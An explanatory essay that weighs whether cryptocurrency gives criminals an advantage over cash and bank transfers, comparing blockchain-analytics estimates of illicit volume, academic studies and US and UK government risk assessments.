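# Has cryptocurrency given criminals an advantage over cash and banks?

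## What would count as an advantage for criminals?

Cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership is recorded on a shared public ledger, kept by many computers with no bank in charge. Bitcoin, the first to catch on, started in 2009. Investors and traders hold cryptocurrency, and some people use it to send money home. Criminals use it to sell drugs online, collect ransoms, run investment scams and move proceeds across borders. It is harder than it looks to tell whether criminals are better off with cryptocurrency than they were with only cash and bank accounts. People on both sides of the argument often cite correct figures that don't measure whether criminals have gained an advantage.

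### The parts of the system

The ledger is called a blockchain. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a list of digitally signed transactions grouped into blocks, each of which carries a short digital fingerprint of the block before. Altering an old block would change its fingerprint and those of all the blocks after it, so the other computers on the network would detect and reject the altered copy. Transactions recorded this way are called "on-chain", and on Bitcoin anyone can read all of them back to the first.

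Payments go from one address to another. An address is a string of letters and digits that software derives from a pair of mathematically linked keys, one public and one private. The owner signs a payment with the private key, and the network checks the signature but not the identity of the person who made it. A wallet is the software or device that stores the keys. If the user alone holds them, the wallet is self-hosted (regulators say "unhosted"). A user who loses the private key to such a wallet loses the money for good. A thief who copies the key can send the money elsewhere, and according to Yaga and colleagues, generally nobody can reverse the transfer.

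In background notes for a workshop, the US standards agency NIST (2026) adds that any single party would struggle to censor payments on an open blockchain, and that fees for these payments vary.

People can create as many addresses as they like without showing identification, but every payment they make is public, so they are not anonymous in the ordinary sense. When a single payment draws on several addresses, those addresses probably belong to the same wallet. *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) relied on this well-known weakness. Attribution means linking an address to a real person, company or group. An illicit address is one that an analyst has linked to a crime or a sanctioned party.

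A cryptocurrency address is usually linked to a name at an exchange, a company that swaps or holds cryptocurrency for customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards, calls such companies virtual asset service providers and wants countries to license and supervise them wherever they are allowed. Its "Travel Rule" also requires them to pass on the sender's and recipient's details with each transfer. In its July update, FATF (2026) reported that 83% of the jurisdictions answering its survey had passed Travel Rule laws, but almost half of those with such laws had yet to take any supervisory or enforcement action under them. How reliably exchanges link names to addresses therefore varies a good deal from country to country.

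A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the same value as a national currency, usually the US dollar. Usually a company, the issuer, takes in dollars, creates a matching number of tokens and promises to redeem them one for one. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) put the market at $316 billion in October 2025, about 8% of the value of all cryptocurrency. Issuers can often stop particular addresses from moving their tokens, which nobody can do with bitcoin.

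### What laundering involves

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that its owner can spend or invest it. *Money Laundering*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, gives the standard account, which has three stages. Placement moves the funds away from direct association with the crime. Layering disguises the trail. Integration returns the money to the criminal from what looks like a legitimate source.

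UNODC warns that the stages of money laundering may be missing, merged or repeated in real cases. In its example, helpers pay drug cash into bank accounts in small amounts, then send the money to a shell company as if paying for services, which combines placement and layering.

The model still helps to show where each medium causes trouble for criminals. A drug dealer paid in cash has a placement problem from the first day, because a bank will ask about a large pile of notes. A thief who steals bitcoin has no notes to place, but has difficulty later, when spending the proceeds. According to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026), criminals often have to turn cryptocurrency into fiat money (money issued by a state, as cash or bank deposits) before they can buy goods and services.

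### Three quantities that sound alike

Cryptocurrency's advantage to a criminal is the gain from using it instead of the next best medium. Two other figures in circulation, the share of cryptocurrency activity that is criminal and the share of criminal money that involves cryptocurrency, do not measure that gain.

Crime can be a small share of cryptocurrency activity even when a large share of criminal money uses cryptocurrency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $10 trillion a year moves on-chain, that $100 billion of it is criminal, and that criminals worldwide handle $200 billion a year by all methods. Crime is then 1% of cryptocurrency activity, but half of all criminal money uses cryptocurrency.

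Suppose a much smaller market has $20 billion on-chain, $10 billion of it criminal, while criminals handle $1,000 billion in total. Half of cryptocurrency activity would be criminal, but closing the blockchain would leave nearly all criminal money untouched, because 99% of it moves by other means.

The criminal share of cryptocurrency activity can change while cryptocurrency's share of all criminal money stays the same, and vice versa. If speculators buy more cryptocurrency, for example, total activity grows and the criminal share of it falls, even if criminals change nothing. Foley and colleagues saw something close to this in bitcoin, where from 2016 the criminal share fell while the criminal amount kept rising. They attributed the fall partly to mainstream and speculative interest and partly to the arrival of rival coins that conceal more.

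Both denominators are also uncertain. On-chain totals can count the same dollar several times as it moves between addresses, and counting users or transactions instead of dollars can give a different share. UNODC puts M, the money laundered each year, at 2–5% of world GDP, a range wide enough to change C/M by a factor of two and a half, and says the total is difficult to estimate.

Even if we knew both shares exactly, we would not know how much criminals gain from cryptocurrency. They might move half of their money through it because it is 1% cheaper than a bank, in which case losing it would cost them very little. Or they might move only 1% through it, all from crimes that could not make money any other way. The U.S. Treasury says that laundering through digital assets remains "well below" laundering through fiat money and other methods, but that digital assets are the main channel for ransomware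 and certain investment scams.

Drug sales raise the same difficulty. Foley and colleagues ask whether online markets made the whole trade bigger or only moved sales off the street, and they leave the question to further research. If a sale would have happened anyway for cash, the dealer gained only what going online saved, and counting the full price of the drugs as a benefit of cryptocurrency would greatly overstate that benefit.

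### A yardstick

The gain can be put in money. Let V be the sum a criminal starts with, f the share lost to fees and price changes, and s the expected share of the rest that someone freezes or seizes. Then:

**Value kept = V(1 − f)(1 − s)**

The advantage of cryptocurrency is the value a criminal keeps by using it minus the value they would keep by using the best alternative. For example, a criminal might have $1,000,000 and three ways to move it. The rates below are invented.

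| Medium | f | s | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 10% | 15% | $765,000 |
| Bank transfers | 5% | 25% | $712,500 |
| Cash | 12% | 10% | $792,000 |

Cryptocurrency beats the banks here by $52,500. But cash was available and does better still, so the advantage is minus $27,000. The choice of comparison settles the sign, and a study that looked only at banks would get it wrong. The margins are thin as well: if the expected seizure of cryptocurrency fell from 15% to 12%, it would draw level with cash. And if the criminal held bitcoin and its price dropped by a fifth before the sale, f would rise from 10% to 28% and the value kept would sink to $612,000. (A price rise works the other way, and f can even turn negative.)

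When no alternative would work, everything criminals keep by using cryptocurrency is an advantage. A gang might lock a company's files from another continent and demand $1,000,000 to release them. Cash would need a courier and a meeting place. A bank transfer would go to an account in somebody's name, and the bank might block or reverse it. If neither would work, the gang would keep nothing without cryptocurrency, so the whole $765,000 it would keep with it would be an advantage. Even if the gang lost 40% to fees and half of the remainder to seizure, its advantage would be $300,000.

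In some cases in between, an alternative exists but only for a smaller crime, so V differs between the two sides of the subtraction. If the same gang could have extorted $50,000 in cash from a local business, it would have kept $39,600 at the cash rates in the table, and the advantage of cryptocurrency would be $725,400.

The formula is a simplification. It treats a 15% chance of losing everything as equivalent to a certain loss of 15%, although most people, including criminals, would prefer one to the other. It also treats f and s as independent, although a criminal may accept a higher f in the hope of a lower s. The U.S. Treasury reports that over-the-counter brokers, dealers who swap cryptocurrency for fiat money directly with clients, can collect substantial fees from criminals for cashing out.

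The value of s for cryptocurrency also depends on when the counting stops, because a blockchain keeps its records indefinitely and an address that nobody can attribute today may be linked to a name in five years. The formula leaves out prison, though a trail that leads to an arrest may harm the criminal far more than losing the money.

It also measures only what the criminal loses. Freezing funds stops the holder from moving them but does not change who owns them. Recovery, when victims or a state receive the money, may come years later or never.

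### Cash, bank transfers and cryptocurrency side by side

The ordinary features of each medium raise or lower f and s, and sometimes V. The US Treasury lists immediate payment, lower cost, wide acceptance and relative anonymity among the reasons cash remains common in illicit trade. But large sums take time and couriers to gather, and anyone carrying more than $10,000 across the US border must report it.

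| Property | Cash | Bank transfer | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Wherever someone can carry it | Between account holders, in most countries | Anyone with internet access |
| Speed | Instant by hand, slow over distance | Seconds to days | Usually minutes or less, at any hour |
| Bulk | Grows with the sum | None | None |
| Reversibility | Only by getting the notes back | A bank can sometimes recall it | The network generally cannot undo it |
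| Traceability | Low; little beyond serial numbers | High for authorities; bank records carry names | Public, lasting trail of addresses; names require attribution |
| Ease of freezing | Police must find the notes | One order to the bank | Easy at an exchange that cooperates and for many stablecoins; hard for bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet |
| Acceptance | Wide in person, no use online | Wide | Limited; spending often needs conversion to fiat money |
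| Price stability | That of the currency | That of the currency | Bitcoin swings; stablecoins aim to match a currency |

For Foley and colleagues, the important difference is between cryptocurrency and cash. Both offer some anonymity, but cryptocurrency works at a distance, so it makes online shopping for illegal goods possible. FATF makes a similar comparison for North Korean arms dealing, judging stablecoin payments faster, logistically easier and potentially less risky than carrying cash over borders. Bank transfers already reach most of the world without anyone having to carry cash, so cryptocurrency's advantage over them is mainly that criminals can do without an institution that knows the customer and can refuse the payment.

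The last column, however, covers both bitcoin and stablecoins, which carry different risks. If a criminal holds bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet, no company can freeze it, but its price can swing widely. Stablecoins remove most of the swing, but the company that issues them may be able to freeze the money, so f falls and s rises. The U.S. Treasury reports that many criminals who use digital assets prefer stablecoins because their value is steadier and they are easy to trade. These criminals may have decided that the risk of freezing is tolerable, or they may have little choice, since the unlicensed brokers who turn their holdings into fiat money typically demand stablecoins, according to FATF.

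## How much cryptocurrency activity is criminal?

Most press coverage of cryptocurrency crime draws on two American companies, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which trace payments on blockchains. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) estimates that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, and TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts the figure at $158 billion. Chainalysis puts the illicit share of on-chain volume below 1%, and TRM Labs puts it at 1.2%, or 2.7% by a new measure of its own. But a 2019 study of bitcoin by Foley and colleagues classed 46% of transactions as criminal.

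The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things in different years. They also depend heavily on the total used as the denominator, which usually gets much less attention than the criminal sum.

Chainalysis and TRM sell tracing tools to police forces, regulators, banks and exchanges. They have a commercial interest in crime looking serious enough to justify buying the tools, but also in cryptocurrency looking mostly clean, which the exchanges among their customers would prefer. It's hard to say which interest is stronger. Outsiders can read the same ledgers, but they can't inspect the companies' full lists of who owns which address, so they have to take a good part of the result on trust.

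### From addresses to a percentage

To estimate criminal activity, analysts must first work out which addresses belong to criminals. TRM's analysts link addresses to criminals or sanctioned parties using police operations, sanctions lists, court cases, public reporting and victims' complaints. Chainalysis used to count an address only if it had documents showing that the address belonged to a particular illicit entity. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), it says that for some types of crime it now also counts suspected addresses, which it identifies from patterns on the ledger and grades from "likely" to "almost certain".

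Next the analysts add up what those addresses received. The total depends on which transfers they count. Suppose a fraudster takes $100 from a victim, moves it to another address of his own and then pays it to a money launderer. Three addresses have each received $100, for a total of $300. If the analysts know that the fraudster owns the first two, they ignore the transfer between them and count $200. If they want only the revenue from crime, they also exclude the launderer's receipts and count $100.

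TRM tries to count only the $100, while Chainalysis is less strict. Of the $40.9 billion Chainalysis first reported for 2024, $10.8 billion was in a catch-all category that includes people and services selling criminals infrastructure, such as laundering services.

To turn the sum into a share, the analysts also need a total for all activity, which the raw ledger overstates. A person who holds $100 of bitcoin in a single piece and wants to pay $10 has to send the whole piece, with $10 going to the seller and $90 returning to the person's own address as change. The ledger then shows $100 moving for a $10 purchase. The total is also inflated when an exchange moves customers' money between its own addresses, and when traders buy from themselves to make a token look popular (wash trading).

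Both companies try to exclude this by limiting the total to "attributed volume", roughly the activity that involves somebody they can identify. Chainalysis requires at least one known party to a transaction and drops payments between two personal wallets. TRM counts activity that involves known services and wallets, plus some clusters of addresses that behave like services. It accepts that it misses some payments between private individuals. Most of those are presumably lawful, so leaving them out makes the criminal share a little larger.

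### What the sums leave out

TRM calls its $158 billion a floor, and it excludes three sorts of activity on purpose.

The first omission is crime that begins in fiat money. If a drug dealer collects banknotes and someone later converts them into stablecoins, TRM doesn't count the stablecoins, because the purchase looks like any other on the ledger. TRM would need information from exchanges and national financial intelligence units to find such money, and it can't get that information consistently.

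TRM also leaves out addresses that nobody has linked to a crime. Some certainly belong to criminals, but many more belong to ordinary users. Where it seems useful, the company calculates an upper bound for this group and keeps it separate from the total.

Finally, it leaves out the later laundering of criminal cryptocurrency, to avoid recounting the same proceeds every time they move. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) gives Chainalysis's separate estimate of laundering in 2025 as more than $82 billion, while TRM saw over $60 billion move from illicit wallets to exchanges and other services. Adding these figures to the headline totals would count a lot of money twice.

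The first two omissions make the estimate too low, and nobody knows by how much. The estimate should leave out laundering if the aim is to measure what criminals earn, but include it if the aim is to measure how much they use the system.

Similarly, Chainalysis generally excludes drug trafficking and other conventional crimes in which cryptocurrency serves only as a means of payment or laundering, because it can't tell these transactions from lawful ones without outside information. It revises its totals when it gets such information. After a court convicted the former head of FTX, a failed exchange, of fraud, Chainalysis added the $8.7 billion in creditors' claims to its total for 2022, though the ledger had not changed.

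Neither company's total covers Monero, a coin designed to hide who pays whom. Chainalysis says it excludes Monero, and notes that the coin is increasingly important on darknet markets, which sell drugs and other illegal goods online. TRM counts addresses on five blockchains, which don't include Monero's.

### Dividing by what?

The published shares imply a total for all activity, which anyone can recover by dividing the illicit sum by the percentage.

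| Estimate | Illicit sum | Published share | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2023, first version | $24.2 billion | 0.34% | $7.1 trillion |
| Chainalysis, 2023, a year later | $46.1 billion | 0.61% | $7.6 trillion |
| Chainalysis, 2024, first version | $40.9 billion | 0.14% | $29.2 trillion |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | at least $154 billion | under 1% | over $15.4 trillion |
| TRM, 2024 | $64.5 billion | 1.3% | $5.0 trillion |
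| TRM, 2025 | $158 billion | 1.2% | $13.2 trillion |
| TRM, 2025, liquidity measure | $158 billion | 2.7% | $5.9 trillion |

Rounding makes little difference. A published 1.2% could be anything from 1.15% to 1.25%, which puts TRM's total for 2025 between $12.6 trillion and $13.7 trillion.

Chainalysis and TRM disagree far more about the total amount of cryptocurrency activity than about the amount of criminal activity. For 2024, Chainalysis's figures imply a total nearly six times as large as TRM's, although both companies say they measured attributed volume. Dividing TRM's estimate of $64.5 billion in criminal activity by Chainalysis's total gives a criminal share of 0.2% instead of 1.3%.

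The fall in Chainalysis's estimate of the illicit share, from 0.61% in 2023 to 0.14% in 2024, is also weak evidence of a change in criminal activity. Its estimate of illicit activity fell by only 11%, from $46.1 billion to $40.9 billion, while the total implied by its figures almost quadrupled. Chainalysis reported that stablecoin activity grew by around 77% that year, which wouldn't be enough to explain the increase. The company adjusted its rules for calculating the total in the same report, and it may also have identified more of the lawful activity.

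TRM has also had trouble measuring total cryptocurrency volume, and appears to have raised its estimate after publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* quotes TRM as putting the illicit share at 1.5% for 2025, 1.7% for 2024 and 3.5% for 2023. The same sentence in the report now on TRM's website gives 1.2%, 1.3% and 2.4%. Both versions put illicit activity in 2025 at $158 billion, so the lower share implies a total about $2.6 trillion higher, a difference more than sixteen times the illicit sum.

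Criminal receipts can grow even as their share of cryptocurrency activity falls. In TRM's current version, they more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but their share fell slightly because the implied total grew by about 165%.

TRM was dissatisfied with transaction volume as a yardstick, so it introduced its other measure, which divides the money criminals receive by the money available and gives 2.7%. In its example, $100 leaves exchanges for the open blockchain, where traders pass it around many times, and $20 of it ends up in illicit wallets. If the trading adds up to, say, $1,000, crime is 2% of volume, but criminals have received 20% of the money.

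TRM describes this measure in two ways. In its findings, it reports that illicit entities received 2.7% of "incoming VASP flows" (VASP is the regulators' term for an exchange or similar company), but in its method section it defines the measure as a share of VASP *outflows*. TRM very probably divided by outflows, because the $100 example and the explanation of the method both concern money leaving these companies. "Incoming" seems to mean incoming to the blockchain.

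Even on that reading, 2.7% is a ratio and not strictly a share, because both totals can count the same money more than once. A customer who withdraws $100, deposits it and withdraws it again adds $200 to the outflows, and TRM concedes that not every outflow is new money. Similarly, if a scammer spends $100 of his takings on a darknet market, the illicit total can include that $100 twice. TRM also removes wash trading from its volume total, but its sanctions figure includes $72 billion from A7A5, a ruble-backed token, and TRM believes that about a third of the trading in A7A5 was artificial.

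The liquidity measure still improves on the volume share in one respect, because it excludes most of the trading that inflates the usual denominator. It is a little over twice the volume share, which gives some idea of how much that trading affects the result.

### Totals that grow after publication

Early in 2024 Chainalysis reported that illicit addresses had received $24.2 billion in 2023, or 0.34% of attributed volume. A year later it had raised its 2023 figure to $46.1 billion, or 0.61%. The implied total volume had hardly changed, so the share rose because the estimate of illicit receipts rose. Chainalysis attributed much of the increase to organisations that sold infrastructure and laundering services to criminals, such as the vendors on Huione, a marketplace based in Cambodia.

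The first version therefore included just over half of what the company counted a year later. That revision was unusually large. Chainalysis says that from 2020 on, it revised its estimates upward by an average of 25% from one annual report to the next.

TRM's revisions have been as large. Its figure for 2023 started at $34.8 billion and later rose above $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and TRM now puts it at $73.3 billion. Some of the increase comes from changes of method rather than from crime that analysts had missed. But both companies expect their numbers to rise because investigations and court cases take time.

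Sources differ on how far Chainalysis's 2024 figure has risen. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* and CVJ.CH's *Mythos* both give a revised total of $57.2 billion. But Chainalysis says that the $154 billion for 2025 was an increase of 162%, which implies $58.8 billion for 2024 (154 divided by 2.62). The figure of $59 billion comes from this calculation. An increase from $57.2 billion would have been 169%, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference.

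About $59 billion is the better 2024 figure to compare with 2025 because it fits the growth rate Chainalysis reported. The $57.2 billion figure may come from a slightly different version of the data. Both are 40% or more above the $40.9 billion first published, and well above the $51 billion that Chainalysis had suggested the total might reach.

These revisions make comparisons between years unreliable. The latest year is always the least complete, so a flat series may hide growth, and an apparent fall may turn into a rise. Chainalysis warned of this when it published its first figure for 2024, which was lower than the figure for 2023 at the time. The 2024 figure is now the higher of the two.

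### What lay behind the 2025 record

The increase from $59 billion in 2024 to $154 billion in 2025 came mainly from sanctioned entities. Chainalysis reports that the money they received rose by 694%, and Asia Times puts the 2025 amount at $104 billion, so they must have received about $13.1 billion in 2024. Without them, the total rose from about $46 billion to about $50 billion.

| Chainalysis figures | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
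|---|---|---|---|
| All illicit addresses | $58.8 billion | $154 billion | +$95.2 billion |
| Sanctioned entities | $13.1 billion | $104 billion | +$90.9 billion |
| Everything else | $45.7 billion | $50 billion | +$4.3 billion |

Sanctions account for about 95% of the increase. All other categories, including scams, thefts, ransomware and drug markets, grew by about 9%. If the starting point were $57.2 billion, that growth would be 13%, and sanctions would still account for 94% of the increase.

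This comparison somewhat understates growth in 2025, however, because the 2024 figures have had a year of corrections and the 2025 figures haven't. Chainalysis first put its 2024 total at $40.9 billion, including sanctioned entities, while its first figure for 2025 is $50 billion without them. Based on these first estimates, crime excluding sanctioned entities grew by at least 22%. Part of that growth may reflect better detection, as the company keeps learning to recognise more kinds of address.

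TRM's figures are less precise but show much the same pattern. TRM counts $93 billion for sanctioned entities and jurisdictions in 2025, up more than 400% from 2024. The 2024 figure was therefore at most $18.6 billion, so this activity accounts for at least $74 billion of the total increase of $93.5 billion.

The total for sanctions depends more on legal decisions than the total for any other category. A drug payment is criminal whoever is involved, but a payment for machine parts may be ordinary trade until a government sanctions the buyer. TRM attributes the growth to new sanctions on large entities and new links between addresses and parties already under sanctions, as well as more evasion. It also warns that the A7A5 volumes include state-aligned commerce and aren't all evasion. The $50 billion figure, or TRM's equivalent of $65 billion, is therefore a better measure of how much fraud,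 theft and drug dealing uses cryptocurrency than the record totals.

The closeness of Chainalysis's total of $154 billion and TRM's of $158 billion is also weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Crypto Valley Journal treats the two companies as independent confirmation of one another, but they are only partly independent. They read the same ledgers and use the same sanctions lists and court records, so they are likely to miss some of the same things. Their totals are also made up of quite different parts. Crypto Valley Journal's *Crypto crime explodes* gives Chainalysis's figure for money received by scammers as at least $14 billion, whereas TRM has $35 billion, partly because it includes addresses that victims have reported. Chainalysis finds $11 billion more than TRM for sanctioned entities. These differences happen to offset one another in the totals.

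Thefts barely affect the illicit total, despite the attention they receive. Chainalysis counted $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, or about 2% of its illicit total. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) covers what Chainalysis calls the largest hack in the history of cryptocurrency. A theft of that size is nearly twice the amount stolen in all of 2025, but it would have raised that year's illicit total by only 4%.

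Stablecoins made up 84% of illicit volume in 2025, according to Chainalysis, against 63% in its first estimate for 2024. Sanctions may also explain most of this increase, so it may not mean that criminals in general are abandoning bitcoin. TRM reports that nearly 95% of the money reaching sanctioned entities was in stablecoins. If that also holds for Chainalysis's $104 billion, sanctioned entities received about $99 billion of the $129 billion in stablecoins that went to all illicit addresses. Stablecoins would then account for $30 billion of the other $50 billion in illicit volume, or roughly 61%.

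This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' data, and it could easily be off by ten points. Still, it suggests that the preference for stablecoins outside sanctions-related activity may not have changed much in 2025. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* also contains an 84% figure, but that is the stablecoin share of verified fraud alone. In 2024, according to Chainalysis, ransomware gangs and darknet markets were still using mainly bitcoin.

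### Estimating the criminals nobody has found

The vendors wait for evidence and raise their totals as it comes in. Foley and colleagues tried to estimate the uncounted illegal activity directly. Using bitcoin's ledger from its beginning to April 2017, they concluded that 26% of users were involved in illegal activity and that these users accounted for 46% of transactions and 23% of the dollar value.

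If 46% of transactions carried 23% of the value, the average criminal transaction was about a third the size of a lawful one. If 26% of users made those transactions, they each made about 2.4 times as many as a lawful user, on average. This pattern is plausible for a market where people bought drugs in small amounts and many other owners bought some bitcoin and left it alone.

The researchers began with users whose illegal activity they could observe. They took addresses from police seizures, darknet market wallets and darknet forums, and grouped addresses that seemed to share an owner. They then used two separate methods to identify other criminals based on the known ones.

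One method sorts users into two communities based on the network of payments between them. Known criminals start in one group and everybody else in the other. The method then checks each user in turn, and moves anyone who trades disproportionately with the other group into it. Each move changes the balance for that user's trading partners, so the process repeats until nobody moves. For example, if an unknown user has made ten payments, eight of them to people in the criminal group, that user joins the group, and somebody who trades mainly with that user may follow in the next round.

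This method judges users by whom they trade with, which works well if criminals mostly deal with one another, as buyers and sellers on a drug market do. But it tends to mislabel a lawful business that happens to have many criminal customers, and to miss a criminal who deals mostly with exchanges.

The other method, detection-controlled estimation, comes from research on crimes and violations that inspectors only partly observe. It treats being a known criminal as the result of two things: the user broke the law, and somebody noticed. Let p be the probability that a user with certain characteristics is a criminal, and d the probability that a criminal with certain characteristics gets detected. Then:

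**Probability of being a known criminal = p × d**

**Probability of being a criminal, given no detection = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)**

The researchers estimate p and d together, from features such as how a user trades and when the user was active. Then they apply the second formula to everyone who hasn't been caught and add up the probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 1,000 users are known criminals and the model estimates that 25% of criminals have been detected. There would then be 240 criminals, or 24% of users, with 180 of them hidden among the 940 undetected users. But if 50% of criminals have really been detected, there are only 120, and 60 are hidden. Doubling the detection rate halves the estimated number of criminals, and nobody can observe that rate directly.

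To estimate d, the chance that a criminal is detected, the model needs a factor that affects d but not whether someone is a criminal. For example, people who used a market before a police raid might be easier to detect than people who arrived afterwards. But the two groups might also behave differently, and then the model couldn't separate that difference from the difference in detection. This problem doesn't justify abandoning the method, because the vendors in effect assume that d is 100% until shown otherwise, and their own revisions prove that assumption wrong. Chainalysis's first total for 2023 was about 52% of its later figure.

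### Why a later study found so much less

In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021), Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar estimated that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of bitcoin's volume, a very different conclusion from the one Foley and colleagues had reached two years earlier. They also found that around 90% of the raw volume on the ledger had no economic meaning. It came from the way bitcoin handles change and from users moving money among their own addresses to protect their privacy. Most of the remaining volume ran through exchanges and similar businesses.

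Makarov and Schoar's 3% is a share of value, so the comparable figure is 23%, which is also a share of value. People sometimes use the famous 46% instead, which exaggerates the disagreement because it is a share of the *number* of transactions. Comparing by value reduces the gap from about fifteenfold to about eightfold, which is still very large.

Removing meaningless transfers from the ledger makes the total smaller, so if the criminal sum stays the same, its share rises. That cleanup therefore can't have lowered the result. It would have done so only if much of the apparent crime had been people moving their own money around.

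Much of the difference is probably due to the periods studied. Foley and colleagues used data ending in April 2017, before that year's large rise in bitcoin's price, and reported that the criminal share had been falling since 2016. Makarov and Schoar's data covered several more years, in which investors and traders brought in enormous sums that would have reduced the criminal share further.

How a study treats unknown users also matters, perhaps as much. Makarov and Schoar added up flows involving parties they could identify, as the vendors do. Foley and colleagues started with identified criminals and used a network method to infer many more, whom Makarov and Schoar would treat as users of unknown type. Counting only identified parties tends to give too low a figure, while inferring criminals from the network can err in either direction, depending on how well the known drug-market users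 represent everyone else.

A fair test would apply both methods to the same years of data and divide by the same total. Without one, nobody can say how much of the eightfold gap comes from the different years and how much from the different methods. Foley and colleagues' figures seem acceptable as a rough description of early bitcoin, when darknet markets were among the few places to spend it, but it seems quite unreasonable to quote their 46% as a figure for cryptocurrency today. Makarov and Schoar's figures are closer to the present market, though their data also predate the stablecoins and sanctions flows that now dominate the totals.

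If criminals had received 23% of the $13.2 trillion that TRM's figures imply for 2025, they would have taken about $3 trillion, nineteen times what TRM found. TRM's largest known revision so far roughly doubled a year's figure, and a similar revision to the 2025 figure would bring the share to 2.4%. Crimes that begin in fiat money would add an unknown amount, since nobody has measured them on-chain. But they would have to be many times larger than all the crime the companies can see before crime made up even a tenth of the value moved.

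Dollar figures can't show what share of cryptocurrency users break the law with it. A few sanctioned businesses can together move $100 billion, while a million drug buyers spending $200 each account for $200 million, about a tenth of one percent of TRM's illicit total. Foley and colleagues counted users as well as dollars, but the vendors' headline shares count only dollars, so we can't tell from them whether one user in a hundred breaks the law or one in ten does.

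## How much criminal money moves through cryptocurrency?

The vendors estimate that at most a few percent of the money moving on-chain is criminal. Cryptocurrency's share of all the money criminals launder is harder to estimate, because most of that money moves through cash, companies and bank accounts that outsiders can't inspect.

The American and British government assessments both describe cryptocurrency as a smaller channel for criminal money than several others, but neither measures its share. The only way to get a percentage is to divide a vendor's count of criminal cryptocurrency by an estimate of global money laundering, and that estimate is poorly sourced.

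### The American comparison

The U.S. Treasury wrote in March 2026 that laundering through digital assets "remains well below" laundering through fiat money and other methods. That finding covers 2024 and 2025 and is based on court documents, Justice Department announcements, regulators' enforcement actions and analysis of suspicious activity reports, which banks and other regulated companies file when a customer's dealings look suspicious. Officials also consulted investigators and regulated companies, and relied on what law enforcement told them where they had no public source. Some of the cases are indictments, whose allegations no court has yet tested.

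None of this measures volume, and the Treasury gives no ratio. "Well below" could mean a third or a hundredth.

The evidence also misses some laundering through both cryptocurrency and cash. An offshore exchange that ignores American law doesn't file suspicious activity reports, so its customers' laundering comes to light mainly when the money reaches a bank or a compliant exchange. But drug cash that a courier drives over the Mexican border doesn't produce a report either, unless somebody finds it. Court cases depend on what investigators can solve. A public ledger may make cryptocurrency cases easier to prove, but launderers who live abroad are harder to arrest. It's hard to say whether the evidence overstates or understates cryptocurrency's role relative to cash and banks.

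The size of the underlying crimes supports the verdict better. Fraud and drug trafficking generate hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to the U.S. Treasury. It also cites an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that the federal government alone loses $233–521 billion a year to fraud. TRM Labs counted about $65 billion in criminal cryptocurrency receipts worldwide in 2025, excluding sanctioned entities. The low end of the federal fraud estimate is more than three times TRM's total, which includes only the crime it can detect.

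This check is rough because the auditor's data cover 2018–2022, which included emergency spending during the pandemic, and because fraudsters don't launder everything they take. Much fraud of every kind also goes unreported. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that American consumers lost up to $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, about fifteen times the $12.7 billion they reported. Cryptocurrency scams may go unreported just as often.

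### From "far below" to "well below"

The US Treasury's *2024 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* described the use of virtual assets for laundering as "far below" that of fiat currency. The 2026 edition's wording is a little weaker, which might mean that the gap has narrowed. That edition also reports that criminals have become more familiar with digital assets and commit more crime with them, and that monthly transactions on a group of public blockchains almost doubled in a year, to 3.8 billion. But neither edition gives a figure for its comparison, and the wording could easily have changed without any change in the facts.

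The agreement between the two editions matters more. The Trump administration produced the second, in which it praises the new American law on stablecoins and says it wants American companies to lead the industry. A wish to play down the industry's crime problem probably doesn't explain the comparison, because the Biden administration, which was much less friendly to cryptocurrency, had made an even stronger one in the first edition two years earlier.

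### Britain's estimates

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, gives annual figures for several methods of moving criminal money in its *National Risk Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing 2025* (2025), with varying degrees of confidence. Some of the figures come from the National Crime Agency (NCA). The document draws on more than 300 assessments, datasets and questionnaires from law enforcement and supervisors, and on over 250 responses from regulated businesses.

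| What officials estimated | Annual sum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cash generated in the UK | Over £12 billion | "Highly likely" |
| Trade-based laundering | Over £10 billion | "Likely" |
| Laundering through property | Up to £10 billion | "Realistic possibility" |
| Illicit cryptocurrency transactions linked to the UK | $1.7–5.1 billion (about £1.3–4 billion) | A range only |

The conversion to pounds uses the exchange rate implied by another pair of figures in the same assessment. On these numbers, there is between a ninth and a third as much illicit cryptocurrency as criminal cash.

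The rows can't be added to get a national total, because the same pound can appear in three of them. Trade-based laundering is often part of a larger scheme that also involves cash, and criminals often buy property with money they have already laundered in some other way.

The same assessment rates the laundering risk from cryptocurrency businesses as high, up from medium in 2020, according to *Business crime*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The rating doesn't measure volume alone, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that cryptocurrency has caught up with cash. Officials score a sector's vulnerabilities and the scale of its use, then multiply the result by a factor that is higher when defences are weaker. A sector's rating can rise because its payments have become faster or it has more dealings with poorly regulated countries.

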